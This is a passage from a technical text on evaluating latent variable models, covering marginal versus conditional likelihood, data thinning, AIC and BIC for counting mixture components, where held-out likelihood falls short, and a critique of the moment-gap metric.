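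Suppose the data are pupils' results and each school has a latent variable. The conditional likelihood applies to predictions for new pupils at the same schools, and the matching cross-validation leaves out one pupil at a time. The marginal likelihood applies to predictions for new schools, so cross-validation has to leave out whole schools. Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal likelihood by default because researchers usually want conclusions that extend beyond the schools or people in the sample.

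If each latent variable has only one observation, as in a mixture or a VAE, the conditional version of WAIC has no clear justification, because removing the observation leaves no data from which to infer its z. Merkle and colleagues show the problem on a well-known analysis of coaching programmes at eight schools, with one estimated effect per school. They multiplied the effects by four to make the schools differ more. On a scale of −2 times the log-likelihood, where lower is better, leave-one-out cross-validation gave 86.0, marginal WAIC 85.5 and conditional WAIC 68.7. Compared with cross-validation, conditional WAIC overstated the model's predictive log-likelihood by about 8.7 nats, or more than one nat per school.

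The ranking of models can also change. In another example, they compared nine factor analysis models of test scores from 295 Dutch students, using the deviance information criterion, an older relative of WAIC. The two models that scored best with the latent variables averaged out scored worst without averaging. The conditional scores also varied far more between repeated runs of the same analysis, so they were less reliable even for the question they are suited to.

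### Splitting each observation instead of the sample

Some methods define no distribution over the latent variable z, so z can't be averaged out. K-means assigns each row of a table to a cluster, and a low-rank matrix approximation gives each row its own coordinates. Both methods treat these latent variables as parameters. Fitting the other rows doesn't determine the assignment or coordinates of a held-out row, and choosing them by looking at that row uses the data meant for testing.

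In *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) split every observation in two. If a cell contains 40 counted RNA molecules from one gene, a fair coin toss for each molecule assigns it to the training count or the test count, which might give 22 and 18. Doing the same for every cell and gene produces two complete tables with the same rows. We can then cluster the cells using the training table and use those clusters to compute the likelihood of the test table.

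If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, the training and test counts are independent, even though they must add up to 40. For a given total, a larger training count means a smaller test count. But a larger training count also suggests a larger total, and the two effects cancel exactly. Both counts are also Poisson, each with half the original mean. A biased coin divides the information unevenly between training and test.

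Splitting a normal observation x with known variance σ² into training and test parts requires added noise. The training part is a random draw with mean εx and variance ε(1−ε)σ², where ε is the share of the information used for training, and the test part is x minus the training part. If someone uses a wrong variance s², the two parts have covariance ε(1−ε)(σ² − s²). When s² is too small, the parts share noise, and surplus clusters can seem useful. Needing to know σ² is a serious restriction for clustering, because σ² is the variance within groups, which is hard to estimate before finding the groups.

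Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated data sets in each of three settings. Two had gamma-distributed data with 4 and 10 true clusters, and the third had binomial data with 10 true latent dimensions. When they fitted and scored the models on the same data, the loss kept falling as they added clusters or dimensions. With thinning, the average loss was lowest at the true number in all three settings, except when they put only half the information in the binomial data into the training part. Some of the ten dimensions were then too weak to detect, but with 80% in the training part the average loss was lowest at ten. Splitting the data into five parts and holding out each in turn, as in ordinary cross-validation, generally picked the right number more often than a single split did. These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the exact noise distribution,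 including the parameters that thinning requires.

*Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) extends data thinning to more distributions and shows that ordinary sample splitting is a special case. It also proves that a single yes-or-no observation cannot be thinned. Black-and-white images therefore can't be thinned, but a VAE can be checked on ordinary held-out images because it has a prior over z. Mixtures and pPCA also have priors over their latent variables, so held-out rows work for them too. Thinning a mixture's data makes sense mainly when the question is about the particular rows in the table, such as which cells belong together.

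### Prediction or the true number of groups

Nguyen and Nguyen prove, for a simple family of Gaussian mixtures, that no criterion can be best at both prediction and finding the true K. A criterion similar to AIC achieves the best possible rate for the worst-case error in estimating the density. Any criterion whose probability of finding the true K approaches one as the sample grows has a worst-case error that is larger by a factor that grows without bound. This happens because a heavy penalty leaves out components that are only just detectable, which can reduce accuracy more than estimating them badly would.

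For prediction, cross-validated likelihood with the latent variables averaged out is the safest choice, and WAIC is a good substitute if posterior samples are already available. AIC is quicker, but the theory behind it fails when the model has surplus components. The K that predicts best may be smaller than the true number of components, since a small sample may not be enough to estimate them all.

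Recent simulations give strong evidence against using AIC to count groups. *Robust Estimation of Double Autoregressive Models via Normal Mixture QMLE* (2025) fitted 2 to 15 components to the random shocks in a time series. With two, three, four and five true components, AIC gave the right number in only 1, 3, 2 and 6 of 100 runs, and often gave more than eight. With five true components, BIC was right in 68 of the 100 runs. *A right-truncated Poisson mixture model for analyzing count data* (2025) also found BIC very reliable in large samples, while AIC became less reliable as the sample grew. But in small samples, BIC tended to give too few components and AIC was more accurate.

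The number of groups is harder to determine when the groups differ in size. *Integrative Learning of Quantum Dot Intensity Fluctuations under Excitation* (2025) simulated data from three groups 100 times in each of several settings, and both AIC and BIC selected too many groups more often when the sizes were unbalanced. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which resembles BIC but also penalises overlapping groups, sometimes selected too few.

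*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends BIC for the broad structure of a population and says AIC can help in a detailed study of subpopulations. Using AIC this way is risky. In the textbook's own example, with four true components, BIC is lowest at four and AIC at five, so a reader who followed AIC would have looked for a subpopulation that did not exist. The problem can be worse with real data. For stars in a neighbouring galaxy, *Population Mixture Modeling of the Small Magellanic Cloud* (2026) reports that AIC was still falling at eight components, the most tried. BIC was clearly lowest at four; it was 41 higher at three and 33 higher at five. But after the analysis allowed for measurement error, BIC was lowest at six, so the chosen number of components depended on the assumed noise as well as on the penalty.

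The correct number of components may differ from the number of groups someone has in mind. In a simulation for *Turtle shell clustering* (2026), each sample had 210 observations from four normal components, two of them so close together that they looked like one cluster. BIC selected three components in 152 of 250 samples and four in 96. The paper treats three as the more intuitive answer, and its own clustering method gave three every time. But three is wrong if the goal is to find the number of components that generated the data.

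K can also exceed the number of groups, because a single skewed group may need several normal components to describe its shape. Nguyen and Nguyen show that when no candidate is correct, any criterion whose penalty per observation vanishes as the sample grows will eventually choose a K that lets the mixture come as close to the true distribution as any candidate can. BIC is such a criterion, so with enough data from skewed groups it will keep adding components to fit their shape, and K will no longer indicate the number of groups.

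## Deciding whether held-out likelihood measures what you need

A mixture model can predict new data well even when its components don't correspond to real groups. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to compress the data, but a biologist looking for cell types needs the components to match real groups. So whether held-out likelihood is the right score for a latent variable model depends on how the model will be used, even when the likelihood is computed exactly.

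### What the score gets right

Log-likelihood is a proper score, meaning that no model has a higher expected score than the true distribution p₀. This holds because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. Some other plausible scores lack this property. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we score each model by the probability it gave to the outcome rather than by the logarithm of that probability. A model with the correct probability averages 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that is certain of heads averages 0.70. With logarithms, the correct model averages −0.61 nats and the overconfident one averages minus infinity.

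The score also measures how well a model could compress data. Theis and colleagues explain that the negative log-likelihood of discrete data, in base 2, is the average number of bits that an ideal lossless compressor based on the model would need. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible neural network whose density has an exact formula, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow scored 3.464 bits per colour value on new photographs. Each value takes 8 bits uncompressed, so a compressor built on this model could reduce the files to about 43% of their raw size.

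Held-out likelihood also exposes a model that has only memorised its training set. Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, point out that such a model can get a perfect Fréchet inception distance. It can also get a perfect Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises confidently and that cover many classes. Their system encodes each image as a coarse and a fine grid of discrete codes, and two more networks learn the distribution of the codes. For the coarse grid, the average negative log-likelihood was 3.40 on training images and 3.41 on validation images. For the fine grid, it was 3.45 on both.

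So these two networks hardly overfitted, but the likelihoods cover only the codes. For the decoder that turns codes back into pictures, Razavi and colleagues could compare only squared errors, which were 0.0047 and 0.0050. Even with a small average gap, a model may also have copied a few of its training images.

### A good score with terrible samples

Take a model p with an excellent held-out likelihood and a model q that produces nothing but white noise. Mix them so that 99% of samples come from q:

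m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Since q(x) cannot be negative, m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x), and therefore

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − ln 100

A mixture that draws 1% of its images from p and 99% from q has a log-likelihood at most 4.61 nats per image below that of p, however bad q is. Theis and colleagues, who took this argument from van den Oord and Dambre, note that good models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the loss is only about 0.002 bits per value and would barely show in a score rounded to two decimals. In the MNIST comparison by Wu and colleagues, the larger VAE led the larger GAN by 364 nats on test images. The VAE would still lead by about 359 nats if 99 of every 100 images it generated were noise.

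Conversely, a lookup table that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise produces excellent samples but has a very low likelihood on new images. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and a new image has a root-mean-square difference of ten grey levels from the nearest stored one. The log-density at the new image is then 50 nats lower per colour value than at the stored one, or about 154,000 nats lower for a whole CIFAR-10 image.

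Theis and colleagues combine the two constructions by using the lookup table as q instead of white noise. The mixture then produces realistic images 99% of the time and still loses at most 4.61 nats. So anyone with a good density model can also get impressive samples with little loss of likelihood, and neither likelihood nor sample quality reliably predicts the other.

It might seem that something is wrong with a score that hardly notices 99% noise. Theis and colleagues reply that the noisy mixture would still work well in many applications. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing part y of an image from the visible part x. The mixture's prediction for y is a weighted average of the predictions of p and q, and the weight on p is

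α = 1 / (1 + 99 q(x)/p(x))

If the visible part is only 10 nats more probable under p than under q, α is 0.996. With a difference of hundreds of nats, the noise has no practical effect. The same calculation applies to classification, with y as the label. This depends on x containing enough evidence. If only a few pixels are visible, p and q may give them similar probabilities, which leaves most of the weight on the noise.

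Maximum likelihood is also unlikely to produce this mixture. If the weights are free, the first M-step of EM sets the weight of q to its average posterior probability over the training images, which is practically zero. The argument shows only that a model can score well and still often generate bad images. This matters most when the goal is to generate images, because selecting by likelihood alone does very little to rule out such a model.

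### Good predictions with unused latent variables

Likelihood depends only on p(x), which averages over z, so two models with the same p(x) get the same score even if z carries detailed information in one and none in the other. The extreme case is posterior collapse, where the posterior of z equals the prior for every observation. It typically happens in a VAE with an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel or word from z and the ones already generated. If such a decoder is flexible enough, it can model the data without z. When it does, the ELBO is highest if the encoder outputs the prior for every x. This closes the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, and a collapsed VAE can score higher on both than one that uses z.

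Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain the problem by looking at the two terms of the ELBO separately, averaged over the data. The distortion D is the reconstruction term with its sign reversed, and the rate R is the divergence of the encoder's output from the prior, so that ELBO = −(D + R). The rate is roughly how much information the encoder puts into z. The two quantities bound the mutual information I between x and z, which is the average number of nats that one reveals about the other:

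H − D ≤ I ≤ R

where H is the entropy of the data. With unlimited flexibility, moving a nat of information into z raises R by one and lowers D by one, leaving the ELBO unchanged. At one end of this trade-off, R = 0 and the decoder does all the work. At the other, D = 0 and z contains the whole image.

Alemi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known yes-or-no latent variable, which was "yes" with probability 0.7. They added noise so that x revealed 0.5 nats about it. A very flexible model trained on the ELBO reproduced the distribution of x perfectly, yet its rate was 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5, it reached a rate of 0.4999 and separated the two groups almost perfectly. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results. However, they chose the target of 0.5 because they knew how the data were generated. They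 say that a reasonable target is usually not hard to guess, but the ELBO does not help in guessing it.

They also trained VAEs with an autoregressive decoder on black-and-white MNIST digits. The training objective was D + βR, where β = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO and a smaller β reduces the penalty for using z. These four runs had the same architecture, and all figures except β are in nats per image.

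| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | What the decoder did with an encoded digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Ignored it, for example turning an 8 into a 3 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Kept the digit's identity and stroke width, but varied the details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Kept the individual style as well |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Copied it almost pixel for pixel |

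The first two runs differ by 0.3 nats in ELBO, but only the second has a usable z. Its rate of 6.2 nats is reasonable, since identifying one of ten digits takes at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which leaves about 4 nats to describe the handwriting. The last run has the most informative z but by far the worst ELBO, and it generates poor new digits. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, and VAE training already computes both.

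A high rate doesn't prove that z is informative either. The rate equals the mutual information between x and z plus KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where q(z) is the encoder's output averaged over all the data. An encoder that gave every x the same distribution over z, far from the prior, would have a high rate but convey nothing about x. Barkhof and Aziz (2022) point out in *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders* that models can therefore have the same ELBO, rate and distortion but different mutual information. Mutual information measures only how much z reveals about x, not whether a person could make sense of z.

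### Topics that people can recognise

Topic models are a good test of this last point, because people fit them mainly to read the result. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and a document's latent variable is its mix of topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted three topic models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models were probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and the correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They held out a fifth of the documents to compute a predictive log-likelihood.

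They then gave paid online workers two tasks. In the first, workers had to pick out an intruder from a topic's five most probable words. The intruder was a sixth word, improbable in that topic but probable in another. This is easy when the other words belong together, as when "apple" appears among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, and most people spot it. In the second task, workers saw a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics, and had to find the topic that the model had not assigned to the document. Eight workers did each set of tasks.

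The correlated topic model had the best predictive score in three of the six comparisons. In one of these, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, it averaged −7.387 nats per word, compared with −7.427 for LDA, so it gave each word about 4% more probability on average. But people found its topics the hardest to make sense of. Across all the fits, people tended to be worse at spotting intruding words when the predictive score was higher. Chang and colleagues suggest that as the number of topics grows, the topics become too fine-grained to be useful to people.

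It is safer to conclude from the negative relationship that better prediction did not bring better topics than that it made them worse. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first task may be unfair to the correlated topic model, since the intruder can come from a topic closely related to the one shown. Their predictive score is also not strictly a held-out likelihood, because they estimated each test document's mix of topics from the document itself and then scored its words given that mix. This is a version of the conditional likelihood p(x|z), which tends to favour models with more latent dimensions, so some of the apparent advantage of 150 topics over 50 may come from the scoring.

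Researchers responded by replacing likelihood with automated coherence scores, which are high when a topic's top words often occur close together in a reference collection of texts. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found that coherence had become a new target to optimise, and they cited Goodhart's law. They examined forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics and none of which had used human judges. In their own experiment, with at least fifteen workers per topic, one neural model was clearly best on the usual coherence score. With human judges, that model did better at the intruder task, but LDA got better direct ratings. Even with the best automated score, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets of topics did not appear in the human judgements. They also calculated that the eight workers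 per task in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences reliably.

The latest version of the test is closer to what users of topic models do. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) had people read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, name the category, and then judge how well seven more documents fitted it. A model does well if its own ranking of the documents agrees with theirs. LDA, first published in 2003, did at least as well as two newer methods. The best language models' judgments were statistically indistinguishable from those of another human annotator, so the test no longer needs to be expensive. However, the human comparison covered only eight of each model's fifty topics per data set.

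### Spurious states in models of the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem, but they can't ask people whether a latent variable makes sense. They record the electrical spikes of many neurons and fit models in which a few time-varying latent variables drive the activity. In a standard check called co-smoothing, they hide some of the neurons in new trials, infer the latent variables from the others, and compute the log-likelihood of the hidden neurons' spikes.

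Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested this check on data from a known source. The source was a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a small number of latent states, each with its own probability that each neuron fires. Its four states usually followed one another in a cycle. They trained 400 models of the same type, with 4 to 15 states, on its output, and all of them predicted the hidden neurons well. The true states could always be worked out from a trained model's states, but the reverse often failed because many models had extra states and transitions that corresponded to nothing in the source.

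These additions don't worsen prediction if the extra states are duplicates. Two states with identical firing probabilities make the same predictions as one, no matter how the model moves between them. Dabholkar and Barak propose a test designed to make duplicates worsen prediction. They freeze the part of the model that infers the latent states, take a set of neurons that weren't used to train it, and estimate each state's firing probabilities for these neurons from only k trials. A model with duplicates divides the same few observations among more states, so its estimates are noisier.

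To see the size of the effect, suppose a neuron's true firing probability is the same at two time steps. A good model pools the 2k observations from k trials into one estimate, while a model with a spurious state for each time step makes two estimates from k observations each. Estimating a probability from n observations adds about 1/(2n) nats of loss per prediction, as estimating the mean did in the one-mean example. Over both time steps, the good model loses about 1/(2k) nats and the bad one about 1/k. With six trials, these losses are 0.083 and 0.167 nats, but with 600 trials both are negligible, which is why the ordinary score doesn't distinguish the two models.

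In the simulation, Dabholkar and Barak compared only models whose ordinary score was close to or above that of the source. Those that scored low with six trials tended to have many spurious features. They then trained two kinds of neural network on recordings from monkeys solving a maze task. Two networks of the first kind had ordinary scores of 0.3647 and 0.3643, and two of the second kind had 0.3488 and 0.3495 (in bits per spike above a baseline that always predicts each neuron's average rate). Although the scores within each pair were nearly equal, the latent variables were noticeably different.

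Nobody knows the true latent variables in a monkey's brain, so the researchers measured how well each model's latent variables could be predicted from those of all the others. Good models should all contain the true structure, whereas spurious features should differ from model to model. The few-trial score agreed with this measure and the ordinary score did not. This is some support for the few-trial score, but the measure would not detect a spurious feature that most of the models shared. The real recordings also came from a single data set, and the researchers chose k and another setting so that the scores would separate the candidate models.

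### Higher likelihood for the wrong kind of data

A common way to detect anomalies is to fit a model to normal data and flag anything with a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this can fail completely. Their Glow model of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, scored 3.464 bits per colour value on new photographs of the same kind. It scored 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The average log-likelihood was therefore about 2,290 nats per image higher on the house numbers. Another Glow model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. VAEs and autoregressive models behaved the same way. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

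This is consistent with the log score being proper. Propriety concerns comparing several models on the same data, and the score did that correctly here. On house numbers, a Glow model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits, better than the 2.389 bits of the model trained on CIFAR-10. Anomaly detection compares different data under the same model, and even the true distribution can fail at that.

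A model can assign higher density to data from another source than to its own typical samples. For example, a typical draw from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has a squared distance from the centre of about 3,072. Data with half the standard deviation have a squared distance of about 768, so their log-density is about 1,152 nats higher. But the normal distribution would almost never generate such points, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their image results similarly, partly by the smaller variance of the house-number images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* and later work describe the effect as strongest for images that are simpler than the training set. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), such images can lie in regions where the density is high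 but the total probability is tiny.

One remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), and it caught several of the difficult cases. In the normal example, the log-densities of typical draws have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so data that score 1,152 nats too high are easy to catch. But the point with every coordinate equal to 1 would pass, because its squared distance from the mean is exactly 3,072, the average for real draws, although no real draw would look like that.

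Likelihood also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Re-encoding the data with an invertible function changes the log-density of a given observation by the same amount under every model, so it cannot change which model scores best. But the amount can differ between observations, so re-encoding can change which ones look anomalous. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed likelihoods with a diffusion model on features from a pre-trained network instead of on pixels, and matched the best existing detectors. They conclude that the problem is the image space, not likelihood itself. Their method depends on having features that separate normal data from anomalies.

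The problem is still unsolved for models of raw images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several corrections, including ones based on likelihood ratios and input complexity, and objects that they all reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers. Until one of these corrections proves reliable, a detector needs testing on examples of the anomalies it is meant to catch.

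### Matching the score to the purpose

When a model has to predict well and also serve another purpose, Dabholkar and Barak's procedure is a sensible one to follow. They first discarded every model whose predictive score was clearly below the best, then used a second score to choose among the rest. The choice of second score depends on the other purpose.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
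| Lossless compression | Held-out log-likelihood, or the held-out ELBO if the compressor uses the encoder | Future data may differ from the test set |
| Filling in missing values, or classification | Held-out log-likelihood of the missing part given the visible part | A high likelihood for whole observations may hide poor predictions of the part that matters |
| Generating samples | Human or automated comparison of samples with real data, together with held-out likelihood | Sample scores alone reward copying, and likelihood alone tolerates bad samples |
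| Interpreting the latent variables | A task that resembles the intended use, such as sorting documents by topic, or few-trial prediction; for a VAE, also rate and distortion | Good prediction is possible with unused or spurious latent variables |
| Anomaly detection | Error rates on known anomalies of the relevant kind | Unfamiliar data can have a higher likelihood than normal data |

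## Checking means and variances with the moment gap

The moment gap is a simple second score for a latent variable model. It compares means and second moments, and Beaulac proposed it in 2021 as a replacement for likelihood, calling it the moment estimators gap (MEGA). Computing it requires only the prior and the decoder's means and variances, so it avoids the integral for p(x) that makes a VAE's likelihood slow to estimate.

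### Two estimates of the same moment

The second moment of x is the average of x². To find the value that a model implies, Beaulac starts from the law of total variance:

Var(x) = E_z[Var(x|z)] + Var_z[E(x|z)]

The first term is the average variance around the decoder's mean, and the second is the variance of those means as z changes. The second term also equals E_z[E(x|z)²] − E[x]². Substituting this and moving E[x]² to the left gives

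Var(x) + E[x]² = E_z[Var(x|z) + E(x|z)²]

Both sides equal E[x²]. The data provide an estimate of the left side without any model, and the model provides an estimate of the right side without any data. With D measurements per observation, the squares become D × D matrices. If x̄ and S are the mean and covariance of the data, and z₁, …, z_m are draws from the prior, the two estimates are

data: S + x̄x̄ᵀ

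model: (1/m) Σ [Var(x|zᵢ) + E(x|zᵢ) E(x|zᵢ)ᵀ]

Their difference is the second-moment gap. The first-moment gap is x̄ minus the average of E(x|zᵢ). Beaulac reduces each gap to one number with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (He calls the data estimate unbiased, but it is too high by S/n on average, because x̄x̄ᵀ includes the sampling error of x̄. Averaging xxᵀ over the data avoids this.)

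The obvious alternative is to generate new observations from the model and compute their moments. Beaulac's estimate is more precise because it leaves out the noise that p(x|z) adds. For the mean, the variances of the two estimates are

from generated x: (E_z[Var(x|z)] + Var_z[E(x|z)]) / m

from decoder means: Var_z[E(x|z)] / m

and the second can never be larger. How much this helps depends on the model. For an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), the variance for the mean falls only from 5/m to 4/m. For the second moment it falls from 18/m to zero, since both components have a second moment of 5 and every draw of z gives the right answer. A Gaussian mixture doesn't need random draws at all, because a sum over its components gives both moments exactly. Probabilistic principal component analysis (pPCA) doesn't need them either.

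The choice of units and origin affects the metric, although Beaulac writes that arbitrary choices do not. Suppose a model of daily temperatures has the right variance but a mean of 21 °C instead of 20 °C. The second-moment gap is 21² − 20² = 41. In kelvin, the same error gives a gap of 587. Comparing covariance matrices instead of second moments removes the dependence on the origin, and dividing each measurement by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. Without that scaling, the measurements with the largest numerical values dominate the norm.

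### What two moments can distinguish

Suppose the data come from an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), which has mean 0 and second moment 5. With unlimited data, four wrong models would have the following gaps.

| Model | Mean | Second moment | First-moment gap | Second-moment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture, but each variance is 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Same mixture, but weights are 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
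| N(2, 1) alone | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| N(0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two gaps together identify the first three faults. The model in the third row has lost half of the data, which shows up only in the gap between the means. The last model has no gap in mean or variance, although its density at zero is 0.178 and the true density is 0.054. Held-out likelihood would easily distinguish it from the true mixture, which scores 0.17 nats higher per observation, or about 172 nats on a sample of 1,000.

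*Tensor decomposition for learning Gaussian mixtures from moments* (2021) points out that many very different distributions share a mean and variance. Beaulac responds to the single normal case by saying that he designed the metric for complex latent variable models and that nobody has a reason to use it on such a simple model. But a mixture whose two components have both converged to N(0, 5) is a latent variable model, and it has the same zero gap. The EM algorithm will stay at this kind of fit if it starts with identical components.

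### Mixtures fitted by EM have no gap

Beaulac says that the gap grows as a mixture gains components, so that it favours simple models and can act as a penalty on complexity. For mixtures with unrestricted covariances, the EM updates contradict this. *A Component-wise EM Algorithm for Mixtures* (2012) sets them out in the usual form. If rᵢⱼ is the posterior probability that observation i came from component j, the M-step makes

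πⱼμⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ

πⱼ(Σⱼ + μⱼμⱼᵀ) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢxᵢᵀ

Summing these equations over the components gives the first and second moments of the mixture on the left-hand side. The right-hand side becomes the averages of xᵢ and xᵢxᵢᵀ, because the probabilities rᵢⱼ sum to one for each observation. So after every M-step, the mixture has exactly the same first and second moments as its training data, for any number of components. Bing, Kong and Li (2025) write out the same identity in *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* for mixtures whose components share one covariance matrix.

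The identity holds for bad fits too. Take the five observations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 again, with one component collapsed onto the observation 1. EM gives that component a weight of one fifth and gives the other a mean of −0.25 and a variance of 2.19. The mixture has mean 0 and second moment 2, as the data do, while the likelihood goes to infinity. Beaulac cites infinite likelihoods as a reason to want another metric, but his own metric would not detect this case. The mean does not reveal a poor local peak either. *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) proves that at any stationary point of the likelihood it studies, the weighted mean of the fitted centres equals the mean of the true centres.

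Restricting the covariances can produce a gap. A mixture whose components have diagonal covariance matrices still matches the means and variances of the data, but it misses the average covariance between variables within components. This usually falls as more components divide up the data. In pPCA the mean matches, and the gap in the covariance comes from replacing the variances along the left-out directions by their average. Leaving out fewer directions never increases this gap. Choosing a model by its gap on training data therefore tends to favour larger models of both kinds.

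A gap that grows with K may come from random error in drawing z. A single normal distribution has no such error, because every draw gives the same mean and variance. With 5,000 draws from the mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.028. Its distance from the true mean averages about 0.023, because distances are never negative and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Adding components that lie further apart increases this error. A penalty based on the error would bias the choice of model toward small mixtures, but the bias would disappear as the number of draws increased.

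### Beaulac's comparisons

Beaulac first compared the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance between samples, on two-dimensional data. In the first test, the data formed three clusters. Both measures ranked model 4 best and model 2 worst of the four fitted models, but they ordered the other two differently. Model 1 had a smaller second-moment gap than model 3 (2.04 against 3.17), while its MMD was about twelve times model 3's. Beaulac suggests that model 1 fits badly because it has only one peak. The second-moment gap still ranks it second, which is the same weakness as in the hand-worked example.

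The second data set consists of two interlocking half-moons.

| Model | First-moment gap | Second-moment gap | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2565 | 0.5633 | 0.0141 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 0.5248 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.7616 | 0.8126 | 0.000074 |
| 4 | 0.1072 | 0.4851 | 0.000012 |

Model 4 again scores best on both measures. Model 3 ranks last on the gap but second on MMD. Model 3's samples look good in a plot, but Beaulac found that their centre lay at the right-hand tip of the upper moon instead of between the two moons. If the estimate is accurate, the model puts too much probability on one side, and the first-moment gap has detected a fault that is easy to miss by eye. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gap adds useful information to MMD.

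The third test used real data. Beaulac fitted Gaussian mixtures to MNIST and expected about ten components because there are ten digits.

| K | First-moment gap | Second-moment gap | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 2.928 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 3.031 | 0.0111 |
| 6 | 0.258 | 2.925 | 0.0121 |
| 8 | 0.262 | 3.001 | 0.0108 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 2.824 | 0.0089 |
| 12 | 0.264 | 3.094 | 0.0104 |
| 14 | 0.245 | 2.926 | 0.0084 |

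Ten components give the smallest gap in both moments, whereas fourteen give the best MMD. Beaulac says the measures agree that ten and fourteen fit best, but six components have a slightly smaller second-moment gap (2.9254) than fourteen (2.9259). The gap for ten is only 3.5% below the gap for six, and the results have no error bars or repeated runs.

The gap also does not appear to grow with K, since two and fourteen components have almost the same values. If EM produced these mixtures and Beaulac compared them with their own training images, the first-moment gap should be zero in every row, even with restricted covariances. Random error is the most likely explanation for values around 0.25, whether from the draws of z or from using different images for the comparison. The two gaps also rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.88 across the seven fits, as would be expected if they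 shared the same random draws. Beaulac does not report the number of draws or the type of covariance for this test. Until someone repeats it with exact moments, the minimum at ten is weak evidence for ten components.

### Using the gap as a penalty

Beaulac also uses the gap to choose between models and to train them. For mixtures he picks the number of components that maximises

log-likelihood − λ (first-moment gap + √second-moment gap)

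where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On his simulated three-component data, where likelihood alone had chosen 20 components, this still chose 20 for small λ, then three, then one for large λ, with no other sizes along the way. There is no automatic way to set λ, as he acknowledges, and he suggests using a validation set. A value that works on one data set may fail on another, because the total log-likelihood grows with the number of observations and the gap does not. A change of units also alters how much the penalty weighs against the likelihood.

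Beaulac's most impressive result with mixtures is on anomaly detection. The ionosphere data set has 351 observations of 33 variables, and 126 of the observations are known outliers. He fitted mixtures to all 351 and labelled the 123 with the lowest likelihood as outliers. The number of components was 20 when selected by AIC and three when selected by the penalised likelihood.

| Choice | Components | Outliers found | Outliers missed | False alarms |
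|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, as Beaulac computed it | 20 | 67 | 59 | 56 |
| Likelihood with moment-gap penalty | 3 | 103 | 23 | 20 |

A random sample of 123 observations would include about 44 outliers, so both choices beat chance, and the smaller mixture is clearly better. One plausible reason is that the outliers were among the data used for fitting. With 20 components, some can fit groups of outliers and give them a high likelihood.

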